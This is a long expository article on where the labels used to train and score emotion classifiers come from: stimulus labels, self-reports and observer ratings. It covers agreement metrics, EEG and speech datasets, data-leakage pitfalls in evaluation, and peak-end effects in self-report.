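# Stimulus labels, self-report and expert annotation as ground truth for emotion recognition

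## What does an emotion label record?

Emotion recognition uses software to identify a person's emotion from recordings of their face, voice, writing, or body and brain activity. Developers train an emotion classifier on many recordings, each paired with a label such as "fear" or "happiness", so that it can label new ones. They then score it by how closely its output matches the labels on recordings not used in training. The labels used for training and scoring are called the ground truth, even if they are wrong. They come from three sources. A stimulus label is the emotion that researchers chose a film clip, task or other stimulus to produce, and everyone exposed to that stimulus gets the same label. A self-report is a person's label for their own emotion. An observer label comes from someone else who watches the person, listens to them or reads their words.

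Suppose a researcher records a viewer's face during a horror film scene, chosen because it frightens most people, and labels the recording "fear". The viewer finds the monster ridiculous and afterwards ticks "amused". Three observers watch the recording, see very little movement in the face, and settle on "neutral". All three labels are accurate, because the first describes what the researcher showed, the second what the viewer felt, and the third what an outsider could see. A classifier that outputs "amused" for this recording is right according to the self-report but wrong according to the other two labels.

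Speech researchers face the same problem with acted recordings, where the counterpart of a stimulus label is the intended emotion, which a director tells an actor to portray. Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026), in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, argue that the intended emotion, the emotion that listeners hear and the emotion that the speaker reports are observations of different constructs. They distinguish the choice among these from reliability, which is how consistently raters label the same material. Listeners can agree perfectly without establishing what the speaker felt. A label is valid if it measures what people say it measures. Label noise is a separate problem, such as when the amused viewer ticks "afraid" by accident and the self-report is wrong about the viewer's own state. Disagreement between sources is not rare, and in the customer-service conversations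 of *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants often reported fear, relief or admiration where outside annotators had marked none.

### The parts of an emotional episode

Psychologists have not settled on a definition of emotion, but they agree fairly well about its parts (Scherer and Moors, cited in *Emotions Represent Evaluative Properties Unconsciously*). Klaus Scherer's *What are emotions?* (2005) gives one influential account of how the parts fit together. It describes an emotion as a short episode that begins with an event, either external (a thunderstorm, another person's behaviour) or internal (a memory). The person appraises the event, or evaluates how it bears on their needs and goals, often very fast and without awareness. This appraisal drives changes in the body, such as a faster heartbeat, along with an urge to act and an expression in the face, voice or posture.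 The remaining part, the feeling, is the person's subjective experience and in this account reflects all the other changes at once.

A stimulus label describes the event. Researchers assign it before anyone has appraised that event, so it may not match the emotion a person goes on to have. In the horror scene, the viewer appraised the monster as silly, and the rest of the episode followed from that appraisal. Scherer (2003), in *Vocal communication of emotion*, warned that one procedure may not put everyone into a similar state, because people appraise events differently. He added that such procedures often produce only weak emotion.

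Self-report corresponds most closely to feeling. No instrument measures subjective experience objectively, and Scherer concluded that the only way to access it is to ask the person. Feeling is only one part of an emotional episode, however, so self-report does not measure the whole. Observer labels correspond most closely to expression, although observers also use what they know of the situation. None of the three sources records appraisal or bodily change directly. Sensors can detect bodily change, but most emotion recognition work uses sensor data as the classifier's input, so the label has to come from another source.

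Evidence is mixed on whether the parts of an emotional episode change together, so a label for one part may not serve for the others. *A Multi-Component Model of Emotion Response Convergence* (Michalska and Díaz, 2025), a review concerned mainly with children and adolescents, reports that many studies find weak or no alignment between bodily, behavioural and self-reported responses. Some theorists expect close alignment only in intense emotions. Others think divergence is normal because people regulate their emotions, which disturbs the links between the parts. Scherer inferred from the many-part definition that emotion has no single gold-standard measure. He noted in 2005 that nobody had ever measured an emotion fully, which would require tracking every part at once.

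### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik described perception as inference from many uncertain cues. He drew it as a lens, with cues fanning out from the object and converging again on the perceiver's judgement. Scherer adapted this picture to emotion in the voice and divided the path from a speaker's feeling to a listener's judgement into encoding, transmission and decoding.

In encoding, the speaker's state alters breathing, vocal fold vibration and articulation, and these changes leave measurable traces in the sound. The traces are called distal cues because they are remote from the listener. Transmission carries them to the listener, who perceives them as proximal cues. For example, the fundamental frequency of a voice is a distal cue, and the pitch the listener hears is the corresponding proximal cue. In decoding, the listener infers an emotion from the proximal cues.

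Each link can fail. The emotion may produce no reliable outward sign. Noise, distance or the limits of hearing may obscure a good cue. The listener may also misread a clear cue, through inexperience or a false stereotype. The observers may have labeled the amused viewer "neutral" because the viewer did not smile, because poor video hid a slight smile, or because they saw the smile and took it for politeness, and the label would be the same in each case.

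An early study of personality by Scherer, described in the 2003 review, illustrates how decoding can go wrong systematically. Listeners heard masked speech from men in simulated jury discussions and judged the speakers' personalities. They recognised extroversion correctly because extroverted speakers did sound different and the listeners used the right cues. They also agreed in attributing emotional stability to speakers with resonant, warm, low-pitched voices, but voice frequency in this sample was unrelated to the speakers' emotional stability.

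The model also has a mathematical form. Han, Hoegen and colleagues (2025), in *How Expression, Context and Perspective Determine Judgments of Emotion*, call the relation between the cues and the person's self-reported state cue validity, and the influence of the cues on the observer's judgement cue utilization. One can express both as correlations. If whatever the measured cues leave unexplained on the two sides is unrelated, then

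accuracy = cue validity × cue utilization × match

where accuracy is the correlation between state and judgement, and match is the correlation between the best prediction of the state from the cues and the best prediction of the judgement from the same cues. With a validity of 0.5, a utilization of 0.8 and a match of 0.9, accuracy comes to 0.36. Attentive observers cannot make up for cues that say little about the state.

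Bänziger, Hosoya and Scherer (2015), in *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication*, fitted models of this kind to 304 vocal portrayals by German- and French-speaking actors. Arousal, meaning how activated a person is, was central to what listeners inferred. Perceived qualities such as roughness and instability also mattered a good deal, but the available acoustic measures explained them poorly. The study used the intended emotion as the speaker's side of the lens, so its results concern how well the actors conveyed emotions to listeners, not what the actors felt.

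A classifier has the observer's role in this scheme. If developers train it on self-reports, it has to learn cue validity. If they train it on observer labels, it learns cue utilization, including any stereotypes the observers share. A stimulus label falls outside the lens model because the event comes before the state that the person encodes. Han and colleagues conclude from this kind of distinction that labels from the person suit predicting reported feelings, while labels from detached observers suit predicting what bystanders will think and do. They also consider the partner in an interaction, whose judgement can differ from a bystander's because the partner has a stake in the outcome.

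### Categories, valence and arousal

Labels differ in format as well as source. In the older and simpler format, the rater picks one category from a list, such as anger, fear or sadness. The main alternative places an emotion on continuous scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal (called activation in some papers) runs from calm to excited. *DEAP* (Koelstra, Mühl and colleagues, 2012) gives sad and stressed as examples of low valence, happy and elated as examples of high valence, bored as an example of low arousal and alert as an example of high arousal. Some researchers add dominance, which runs from helpless to in control and helps to separate fear from anger, since both are unpleasant and high in arousal.

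Any source can supply either categories or scale ratings, and the format affects how large a disagreement looks. The horror scene's "fear" and the viewer's "amused" don't match as categories. On scales, they are at opposite ends of valence but could be quite close in arousal if the viewer was highly amused without showing it.

SEED is a typical dataset with stimulus labels. The BCMI laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University recorded EEG, the brain's electrical activity measured by electrodes on the scalp, while 15 people watched 15 film clips. According to BCMI's *Stimuli and Experiment*, each person did the experiment three times, producing 675 recordings, and each recording has the label of its clip: negative, neutral or positive. The viewers also filled in a questionnaire about their reactions after each clip, but the released files use the clip labels. The successor, SEED-IV, has four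 categories (happy, sad, fear and neutral), according to BCMI's *SEED Dataset*.

DEAP has a similar setup but uses self-report as its ground truth. Koelstra and colleagues recorded EEG and other bodily signals from 32 people as they watched 40 one-minute excerpts from music videos. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Dataset Summary*, participants rated their valence and arousal directly after each video, on a nine-point scale illustrated with small cartoon figures. One video can therefore have 32 different labels. DREAMER, which pairs EEG and heart recordings with film clips, also uses its viewers' own ratings.

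Observer labels are the most common kind in speech. MSP-Podcast is a large English podcast dataset, and the version used in *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) has 151,654 excerpts from 2,172 speakers. At least five crowd workers label each excerpt. They rate valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 7, and the ratings for each attribute are averaged (*How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, 2026). Workers also choose a main emotion from eight named categories and "other". They can add secondary emotions from a list of 17 options (*Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, 2025). If the workers reach no clear majority on the main emotion, the excerpt is labelled "mixed". These crowd workers have no long training. Labels count as expert annotation when the observers have learned a coding scheme.

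A few datasets hold several kinds of label for the same recording. In IEMOCAP, ten actors performed dialogues, untrained listeners rated the emotions, and six of the actors later rated their own improvised scenes. *The expression and perception of emotions* (Busso and Narayanan, 2008) compares the actors' ratings with the listeners'. Emozionalmente, the Italian corpus that Giordano and colleagues studied, pairs the intended emotion of each of its 6,902 clips with five listeners' votes. If three listeners vote for joy and two for surprise, researchers can label the clip as joy or keep the shares, 0.6 and 0.4, as a soft label.

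### Measuring accuracy and agreement

Take 100 invented clips that two raters have sorted into "neutral" and "fear".

| | Rater B: neutral | Rater B: fear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: neutral** | 78 | 10 | 88 |
| **Rater A: fear** | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| **Total** | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The raters agree on 80 clips, which sounds respectable. But both of them call nearly everything neutral, so they would agree on most clips even if they paid no attention to them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

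κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

P is the observed agreement, 0.80, and E is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Both raters would choose "neutral" by chance on 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.4% of the clips and "fear" on 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4%, so E is about 0.789. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about 0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If the raters had used the two labels equally often and still agreed on 80 clips, E would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.6. Kappa is low because Rater B chose "fear" for only two of the 12 clips that Rater A labeled "fear".

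If Rater A's labels are the ground truth and Rater B is treated as a classifier, accuracy (the share of recordings on which the classifier matches the label) is 80%. Unweighted average recall (UAR) is the mean of the hit rates for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The hit rates are 78 out of 88 for neutral and 2 out of 12 for fear, which gives a UAR of 0.53, hardly above the 0.5 expected from guessing between two classes. A program that always answered "neutral" would have a higher accuracy, 88%, but a UAR of exactly 0.5. Chance-level UAR falls as classes are added, to about 0.14 for the seven emotions of Emozionalmente.

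Fleiss' kappa extends the correction for chance to larger groups of raters. Busso and Narayanan obtained values of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 for the emotion categories in IEMOCAP, depending on which raters they included. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be calculated when some ratings are missing, and on a numerical scale it can treat 2 against 3 as a smaller disagreement than 2 against 7. The listeners in Emozionalmente reached an alpha of 0.476, so they disagreed about half as much as expected by chance. Giordano and colleagues found that the emotion with the most votes still matched the intended emotion on 79.1% of the clips. Pooling five votes cancels out many individual disagreements, whereas alpha counts them all.

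Valence and arousal ratings need a measure for numbers. The ordinary correlation coefficient has a drawback that *The Influence of Annotation, Corpus Design, and Evaluation* (2016) points out, which is that it ignores any constant difference between two series. The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) penalises such differences:

CCC = 2 · cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

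Here cov is the covariance, which is large when the two series rise and fall together, and var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the labels for three clips are 3, 4 and 5 and a classifier outputs 5, 6 and 7, the ordinary correlation is a perfect 1, but the CCC is only 0.25 because every output is two points too high. Outputs of 3.5, 4 and 4.5 have the right mean and order but too little spread, so the CCC is 0.8. El-Tawil and colleagues use the CCC to score classifiers against labels and to compare people's self-reports with observers' ratings of the same people.

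## How are stimulus labels made, and what can a classifier learn from them?

Researchers settle stimulus labels before the main experiment. They collect candidate clips, show them to pilot raters, keep those that most clearly produced the intended emotion, and label each one. The label then applies to every second of every viewer's recording. Screening can eliminate most candidates. MPED, a Chinese dataset of EEG and other bodily signals, uses 28 clips chosen from 1,500, according to *EEG based Emotion Recognition* (2022).

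### From candidate clips to labels

Zheng, Zhu and Lu (2016), in *Identifying Stable Patterns over Time for Emotion Recognition from EEG*, describe picking scenes for SEED by hand from well-known Chinese films, because a viewer's native culture may affect the reaction. They wanted clips that needed no explanation and produced a single emotion, and they kept the whole set short enough not to tire the viewers' eyes. Twenty pilot participants gave each clip a score from 1 to 5 and a keyword (positive, neutral or negative). The final set had fifteen clips with a mean score of 3 or more, five for each emotion, each about four minutes long.

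The viewers in the main experiment were students who had not taken part in the pilot, and their three sessions were at least a week apart. After each clip, they reported on a questionnaire what they had felt, how strongly, whether they had seen the film before and whether they had understood it, but their answers did not affect the labels.

A mean of 3 is a modest threshold, because ten pilot raters scoring 5 and ten scoring 1 would reach it. The real ratings were probably less divided, but the mean still describes only an average viewer, and researchers then apply the label to people outside the pilot. Zheng and colleagues themselves wrote that researchers cannot, even in theory, obtain the true emotion label for an EEG recording, because emotion varies with time, context, language and culture.

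In SEED, each emotion label also corresponds to a different film genre. All five negative clips come from two films about disasters, *Tangshan Earthquake* and *Back to 1942*. The positive clips come from three comedies, and all five neutral clips come from one documentary, *World Heritage in China*.

*MAD* (Guo, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) used 50 raters to choose 16 clips from 50 candidates. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Emotion Annotation* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) accepted a video only if all three trained raters agreed on its target emotion. A recording's label also depends on the list of categories, so it can change even though the viewer's reaction stays the same. *MAD* labels its clips with seven emotions and also merges these into four. In the four-emotion version, two clips chosen for anger count as "fearful", and a documentary about mosquitoes, chosen for disgust, counts as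 "sad".

Psychologists who validate film clips check how individual viewers respond. James Gross and Robert Levenson, in *Emotion Elicitation Using Films* (1995), evaluated more than 250 films and showed a selection to 494 people. Their hit rate for a clip is the share of viewers who report the target emotion at least one point more strongly than any other emotion. The final 16 clips worked for amusement, sadness, disgust and several other states, but less well for fear. Alexandre Schaefer and colleagues, in *Assessing the Effectiveness of a Large Database of Emotion-Eliciting Films* (2010), started from scenes that 50 film experts remembered as emotional, and had 364 people rate the resulting clips. If a stimulus label is meant to represent what viewers felt, it is wrong for every viewer who doesn't count as a hit. For a clip with a hypothetical hit rate of 80%, a fifth of the recordings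 would be mislabeled by this strict criterion.

### Tasks and acting instructions

A stimulus can be a task as well as a film. WESAD, a dataset for detecting stress with wearable sensors (Philip Schmidt and colleagues, 2018), labels data from 15 participants by experimental condition. Participants had neutral reading material in the baseline condition, watched funny clips in the amusement condition, and gave a speech and did mental arithmetic in front of a panel in the stress condition. The panel makes most people nervous, but giving a speech changes a person's breathing whether or not they are nervous, so a classifier that separates "stress" from "baseline" may partly be detecting speech.

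For CREMA-D, a dataset of acted speech (Houwei Cao and colleagues, 2014), 91 actors spoke 12 fixed sentences with happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust or no emotion. Human raters recognised the intended emotion 40.9% of the time from the voice alone, 58.2% from the face alone and 63.6% from both, where guessing among six options would give about 17%. So a label taken from the instruction given to the actor often differs from what people perceive, especially when they only hear the voice. Because the actors say the same words with different emotions, a classifier cannot infer the label by recognising the sentence, as it can by recognising the film clip in SEED.

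### The case for stimulus labels

Despite the misses, stimulus labels have advantages. They are an almost error-free record of which clip was playing, because they don't depend on anyone's memory or report. Another laboratory with the same clips can reproduce them exactly. Researchers can also choose how many examples each emotion gets. SEED has five clips for each of its three emotions. When Zheng and colleagues instead sorted DEAP's recordings into four groups by the viewers' own ratings, the smallest group had 10,962 examples and the largest had 21,420.

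Stimulus labels also do not depend on how each participant uses a rating scale. Suppose two viewers find a music video equally pleasant, but one rates it 4 out of 9 and the other 6. Researchers commonly split DEAP's ratings at 5, so the two recordings get opposite labels. Zheng and colleagues discarded recordings rated between 4.8 and 5.2 to reduce this problem, but that would not help with these two viewers. Guo and colleagues had both kinds of label for MAD and used stimulus labels whenever they tested a classifier on new people, so that differences in self-assessment would not affect the comparison.

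This is a good argument when the question is whether brains respond differently to different kinds of clips. It is weaker when the classifier is supposed to recognise what a person feels, because there are several ways to predict a stimulus label correctly without detecting the emotion.

### One label for minutes of film

Zheng and colleagues calculated EEG features for one-second windows. A four-minute clip gives about 240 windows, which all get the same label, including the opening seconds and any scene that only sets up the next one. If a comedy makes someone laugh three times, the stretches between the laughs are labeled "positive" too.

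According to Tang and colleagues, one research team therefore divided each SEED clip into segments and asked 20 annotators whether each segment triggered the clip's target emotion. A segment counted as emotional if a majority agreed. These finer labels are still stimulus labels, because the annotators judged the film and each segment has the same label for every viewer, whether or not that viewer reacted to it.

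*Unsupervised Time-Aware Sampling Network with Deep Reinforcement Learning for EEG-Based Emotion Recognition* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2022) used these segments to test a program that picks out emotional stretches of EEG without using labels. A marked segment counted as found if it overlapped sufficiently with one of the program's selections. The program found 50% of the marked segments in viewers it had not trained on, and 81% when the training data included other recordings of the same viewer. These figures do not count wrong selections, so a program can score higher by selecting more of the recording. When Zhang and colleagues sorted SEED recordings into three emotions using only the selected stretches, accuracy on new viewers rose modestly, from 59.1% to 63.1%.

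Other evidence also suggests that a clip's emotional content is uneven. In *Temporal Analysis of Functional Brain Connectivity for EEG-based Emotion Recognition* (2021), accuracy on SEED using one measure of how brain regions vary together rose from 61% early in the clip to 88% at the end. The paper attributes this rise to the emotion taking time to stabilise. *EEG2Vec* (2022) leaves out the first 30 seconds of each SEED excerpt in case the emotion has not started, and Guo and colleagues keep only the 60 seconds around each clip's emotional peak.

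Tang and colleagues used their own dataset, FIRMED, to test how much the coarse labels reduce accuracy. Twenty people watched one-minute videos and then, during an immediate replay, marked when they had first felt the emotion. The researchers trained eight kinds of classifier twice, once on four-second windows around those moments and once on windows from the whole video. On people left out of training, the classifiers trained on the marked windows were 9.7 percentage points more accurate on average. The best classifier's accuracy rose from 55.2% to 61.4%, with six emotions to choose from.

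Both versions used the viewers' self-reports, so the test measures the effect of timing, not of the label's source. Part of the gain may also come from the video content. If viewers tend to mark the same moment in a video, the marked windows contain the same few seconds of picture and sound, and a classifier could match them across people without detecting emotion.

### Recognising the clip instead of the emotion

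The brain responds to a clip's brightness, cuts, music and speech as well as to whatever is sad or funny about it. If those responses are similar enough across viewers, a classifier can use EEG to identify which clip was playing. With stimulus labels, the clip determines the label, so identifying the clip is enough to predict the label.

In *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, Xu and Plataniotis (2026) measured the extent of this in three published systems. Each system has an encoder, a network that turns EEG into a compact numerical summary. Its developers had trained the encoder to give similar summaries for different people watching the same clip. This is a sensible way to find what viewers have in common, but that includes the clip itself.

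Xu and Plataniotis first trained a simple classifier to identify the clip from the encoder's summary. SEED has 15 clips, so random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. If the encoder captured only the emotion, the classifier could narrow the choice to five clips and be right 20% of the time. The two systems they tested on SEED reached 40% and 44%, so their summaries contained a good deal of information about the individual clip. The test does not separate the effects of picture, sound and story, so any of them could be responsible.

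Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2024), in *Learning Exemplar Representations in Single-Trial EEG Category Decoding*, had found something similar with pictures of objects. When recordings of the same object appeared in both training and test data, almost any classifier could learn to represent the individual object, even though it was trained only on category labels. Xu and Plataniotis adapted the check from this line of work. They put the clips into arbitrary groups, each with one clip of every emotion, so that knowing a clip's emotion doesn't help identify its group. On held-out people in SEED, the two systems were 39 and 47 points more accurate at identifying the group for clips seen in training than for new clips.

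Information about the clip could still be harmless if the final classifier ignored it. To check whether it did, Xu and Plataniotis tested classifiers on held-out people, using either clips that had appeared in training with other viewers or clips that had not. The set of training clips was the same in both tests. On SEED, both systems were about 12 points less accurate on unseen clips. On FACED, a dataset of 123 people and 28 clips, the drop ranged from 2 to 44 points, depending on the system and the number of emotions.

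These figures are corrected because each system's released code uses the test data to choose the best stage of training, which raises scores, especially when the test set is small. The researchers reran the whole procedure with shuffled labels and subtracted the difference that still appeared. For one system on FACED with two emotions, this increased the loss from 11.5 to 17.9 points.

Xu and Plataniotis attribute the loss to memorisation, and call it a lower bound because the encoders had seen every clip during their own training. The small number of clips may also contribute, since a classifier trained on five negative clips may fail on a sixth that produces a different kind of negative emotion. The 44-point loss needs particularly careful interpretation because it comes from the nine-emotion version of FACED, where holding out clips removes some of the few training examples for the emotions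 being tested. Under either explanation, a score on familiar clips is weak evidence of performance on new ones. Recent papers report SEED accuracies of 92% and 98% for new people, but a test on familiar clips cannot show how much of that accuracy comes from recognising emotions rather than clips.

Some older results look more reassuring, but their test clips were not entirely new to the classifier. Zhang and colleagues list six methods, published before 2023, that reached between 83% and 94% on SEED when tested on clips held out from the same person's recordings. When one neutral clip is held out, four other excerpts from the same documentary, *World Heritage in China*, remain in the training data, so a classifier could do well by recognising the documentary's look and pace. A stricter test would hold out whole films, but SEED's neutral clips all come from this one, so none would be left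 for training.

### Recognising the recording

Researchers usually cut each trial, the recording of one person watching one clip, into short windows to get more training examples. If they then divide the windows at random, second 41 of a trial may be in the training set and second 42 in the test set. The two windows share a label and much else. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) lists slow drifts in the signal, fluctuations in electrode contact and the person's background brain state. A classifier can use any of these to recognise the trial and give the label it learned for it.

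Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, measured the effect on DEAP by classifying valence as high or low. With undivided trials, accuracy was about 53%. It rose above 90% when they cut each trial into six windows and split the windows at random between the training and test sets, and it came close to 100% with 60 windows. When they kept all windows from a trial in the same set, accuracy stayed at about 52% for any number of windows, so nearly all the accuracy above chance came from the random split.

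This problem affects any label that stays the same for a whole trial, including self-reports such as DEAP's. Khan and colleagues reviewed 101 papers on DEAP from 2017 to 2023 and judged that 58 had split the windows wrongly. Other mistakes inflate accuracy further. When Khan and colleagues used the test data to help select features, valence accuracy rose from 62% to 77%.

A classifier can predict stimulus labels well above chance from recordings that contain no brain activity. In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) put EEG caps on ten watermelons and recorded each for more than an hour. They divided the recordings into 40 "trials" and assigned labels from four classes, following the design of DEAP. When training and test data included windows from the same trials, a simple neural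 network chose the right class 88.7% of the time. When whole trials were held out, its accuracy fell to 24.7%, about the 25% expected by chance. With the same irrelevant labels, recordings of people listening to speech gave accuracies of 74.4% and 25.3% respectively.

The network could do this by identifying which trial a window came from and then giving the one label it had learned for that trial. It identified the correct trial out of 40 with 97% accuracy, against 2.5% by chance. Filtering the signal did not solve the problem, because high accuracy was possible in every frequency band.

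The importance of slow changes in EEG is disputed. *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), written during a debate about recognising images from EEG, argues that the similarity between recordings made close together lasts seconds, not minutes. In a replication reported there, the effect raised accuracy by less than 10%, compared with about 50% in the criticised study. The watermelon recordings show that a high score is possible without any response to a stimulus, and Khan and colleagues' result on DEAP indicates that the effect can account for almost the whole score in human data too. The watermelon data do not show how large the effect is in any given experiment with people, whose EEG also contains responses to the stimulus.

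The linear smoothing that many SEED papers use makes a random split even riskier. Zheng and colleagues reported 70.8% accuracy without smoothing and 91.1% with a method that assumes emotional states change gradually. Emotions may well change gradually, but so does the contact between an electrode and the scalp, and smoothing preserves both signals. It also makes neighbouring windows more alike, so splitting them between training and test sets leaks more information about the test set into training.

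Even without shared windows, a classifier can use the time of a recording as a clue to its label. Over a session people get tired and electrodes shift, so recordings made close together resemble each other. If a researcher shows all the sad clips in one block late in the session, a classifier can learn to recognise late recordings instead of sadness. *4D Attention-based Neural Network for EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) notes that SEED never shows two clips for the same emotion in a row, which reduces this risk. FIRMED shows the emotions in a fixed cycle: happiness, surprise, disgust, anger, fear, sadness. Every sadness clip therefore follows a fear clip, and any lingering fear would be labelled "sadness" for every participant. Testing on people left out of training does not solve this problem, because they see the clips in the same order.

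### What each data split removes

How researchers split the data determines which of these shortcuts a classifier can still use. The table applies when they also keep the test data out of feature selection and tuning.

| Held out for testing | Windows of the test trials in training? | Test clips in training? | What can still raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random windows | Yes | Yes | Recognising the trial, the clip or the person |
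| Whole trials from the same people | No | Only if someone watched the clip more than once | Patterns specific to the person; drift shared with neighbouring trials |
| Whole people | No | Yes | Recognising the clip; a clip order shared by everyone |
| People and clips together | No | No | Clips from the same film; a clip order shared by everyone |

The second row needs care with SEED, where each person watched every clip three times. Holding out one viewing leaves the other two in training, so Xu and Plataniotis kept all three together. Holding out people is the usual test of whether a classifier works on new people, and it removes shared windows. With stimulus labels, however, the classifier can still get the label by recognizing the clip, because the held-out people watched the same films.

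Which shortcut matters most depends on what determines the label. *CoupleFlow* (2026) addresses a different task, using EEG to identify which of two voices a person is listening to. Windows from the same trial inflated accuracy, but stories repeated in other trials did not, probably because identifying the story doesn't reveal which voice the listener was following. In SEED, the clip determines the label, so a classifier that can identify the clip can predict the label.

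Even the strictest split in the table, which holds out both people and clips, does not remove the effects of clip order. Researchers can deal with those only when they plan the experiment, by giving each participant a different random order. No split can correct a wrong label either, because the label is equally wrong in training and in testing.

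## How are self-reports collected, and what does the delay do to them?

Researchers can avoid the errors of stimulus labels by asking each viewer what they felt, but the answer depends on the question, when it is asked and how the viewer uses the scale. People make momentary self-reports during an episode or directly after it, and retrospective self-reports later, either from memory or while watching a recording.

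### Cartoon figures, joysticks and phone prompts

Many datasets use the Self-Assessment Manikin (SAM), a set of rows of cartoon figures. The valence row runs from a frowning figure to a smiling one, the arousal row from a sleepy figure to an excited one, and the dominance row from a tiny figure to a large one. People pick the figure closest to their state, so they need no emotion words. Miranda, Canabal and colleagues (2021), in *Fear Recognition for Women Using a Reduced Set of Physiological Signals*, object that the figures look more male than female, which could affect how women interpret them.

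With a checklist, people choose emotion words from a list. Some datasets use both checklists and rating scales. In *A Multimodal Database for Affect Recognition and Implicit Tagging*, Soleymani, Lichtenauer and colleagues describe MAHNOB-HCI, for which 27 people watched 20 videos, rated their arousal, valence and dominance, and chose emotion keywords. Miranda and colleagues used this dataset to detect fear, which they defined as low valence, high arousal and low dominance.

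A weakness of emotion words is that people understand them differently. In *La Mort du Chercheur*, Wixon, Allessio and colleagues (2015) gave 81 seventh-grade pupils stickers with emotion words and faces to place on a chart of valence and activation. The researchers expected "anxious" to land high on activation, but the pupils' average was close to neutral, and their placements varied more than for any other word (standard deviation 1.78 on a scale from −3 to 3). The pupils agreed more about valence than about activation. Two pupils who both tick "anxious" may therefore mean different states, although this exercise tested how they understood the words, not how they reported actual feelings.

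Continuous ratings follow an emotion as it changes. The person moves a slider or joystick during the film, and a computer records its position at least once a second. Tianyi Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a phone version in which viewers move a virtual joystick on the touchscreen with a thumb. In other studies, people watch a recording of themselves afterwards and label it.

Outside the laboratory, researchers often use ecological momentary assessment, in which a phone prompts people several times a day to report their current or very recent state. *Support for the coverage EMA* (2026) says the method is meant to shorten the gap between an experience and the report. In a simulation of such a study, participants could still describe individual sounds they had heard over two hours, but the simulation tested memory for sounds, not feelings.

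### One rating per clip in DEAP

The 32 participants in DEAP first read what each scale meant, asked the experimenter questions and practised on an extra video. The experimenter then left the room. After each music video, participants rated their valence, arousal and dominance by clicking anywhere along a line below the SAM figures, so they could give fractional ratings such as 6.3.

Participants also rated how much they liked the video. Koelstra and colleagues asked this separately because people can like a song that makes them sad. Liking and valence still had an average correlation of 0.62, while the correlation between valence and arousal was only 0.18. Neither valence nor arousal ratings drifted noticeably over the session, which suggests that fatigue did not push them up or down, although it may have made them more erratic.

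Ratings varied widely even among videos chosen to produce the same combination of valence and arousal. Koelstra and colleagues suggest that musical taste, general mood and interpretation of the scale may explain this. Taste and mood can change what someone feels, so the ratings should reflect them. Differences in how people interpret the scale are a measurement problem, and researchers cannot distinguish them from differences in feeling with only a single rating per video.

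DEAP's ratings count as momentary because viewers gave them directly after each video. But each rating is also a summary of the whole video, so a viewer who found the first half irritating and the second half charming had to combine both reactions into one number.

### How people sum up an episode

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, compared people's live ratings with the summaries they gave afterwards. They showed 32 students pleasant and unpleasant clips, such as a puppy playing with a flower or a medical film of an amputation. The students showed how they felt from moment to moment by moving a knob, which controlled a row of coloured lights above the screen so they could keep watching the film. After each clip, they marked on a line how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall. Half of the students saw a clip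 at full length, and the others saw roughly the first third.

The most intense live rating, or peak, correlated with the overall rating at about 0.77. The clip's length correlated with it at only 0.13 for pleasant clips and 0.25 for unpleasant ones. Longer unpleasant clips got worse overall ratings, but mainly because the students felt worse as the clips went on. After controlling for the peak and the feeling at the end, Fredrickson and Kahneman found almost no relation between length and the overall rating (0.06 and −0.02), even though the students had noticed the difference in length. The researchers called this duration neglect.

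The peak-end rule predicts a person's overall rating of an experience from the average of its most intense moment and its last one. In an earlier experiment that Fredrickson and Kahneman describe, people read another person's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The longer series adds five more minutes of discomfort, so its total is higher (19 versus 15), but its average of peak and end is lower (6 versus 8).

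*All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes, found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and later summaries, and essentially no effect of duration. But the plain average of all the moments predicted the summaries about as well. Peaks, ends and averages tend to rise and fall together, so it is hard to tell which of them people use. The evidence that people neglect duration is therefore stronger than the evidence that they ignore everything except the peak and the end.

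Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, studied 32 students using a vocabulary app. The students' overall ratings correlated more strongly with the average of the peak and end ratings (0.76) than with the average over all the app's pages (0.31). The sample was small, and the students rated the individual pages while watching a replay, so those ratings may also contain memory errors.

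Later reports also depend on the wording of the question and the length of the episode. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) analysed reports from 1,889 people in daily life. Peaks and ends disproportionately influenced later judgements of well-being, but the effect depended on whether the question was global or more specific. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) reviews research indicating that the peak-end pattern weakens after about three to seven weeks. When people evaluated a whole day, the duration-weighted average of their feelings best predicted their answer, and the end of the day had little effect.

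Like a stimulus label, a summary rating can be wrong for much of a recording. A viewer who laughed only during the last ten seconds of a one-minute video may honestly answer "very amused".

### Reporting from experience or from belief

People can also answer from what they believe about themselves. Robinson and Clore (2002), in *Belief and Feeling*, proposed that people recall particular experiences when asked about the present or the recent past. When asked about the last few months, they can no longer recall enough experiences and rely on general beliefs instead, such as "I'm a cheerful person".

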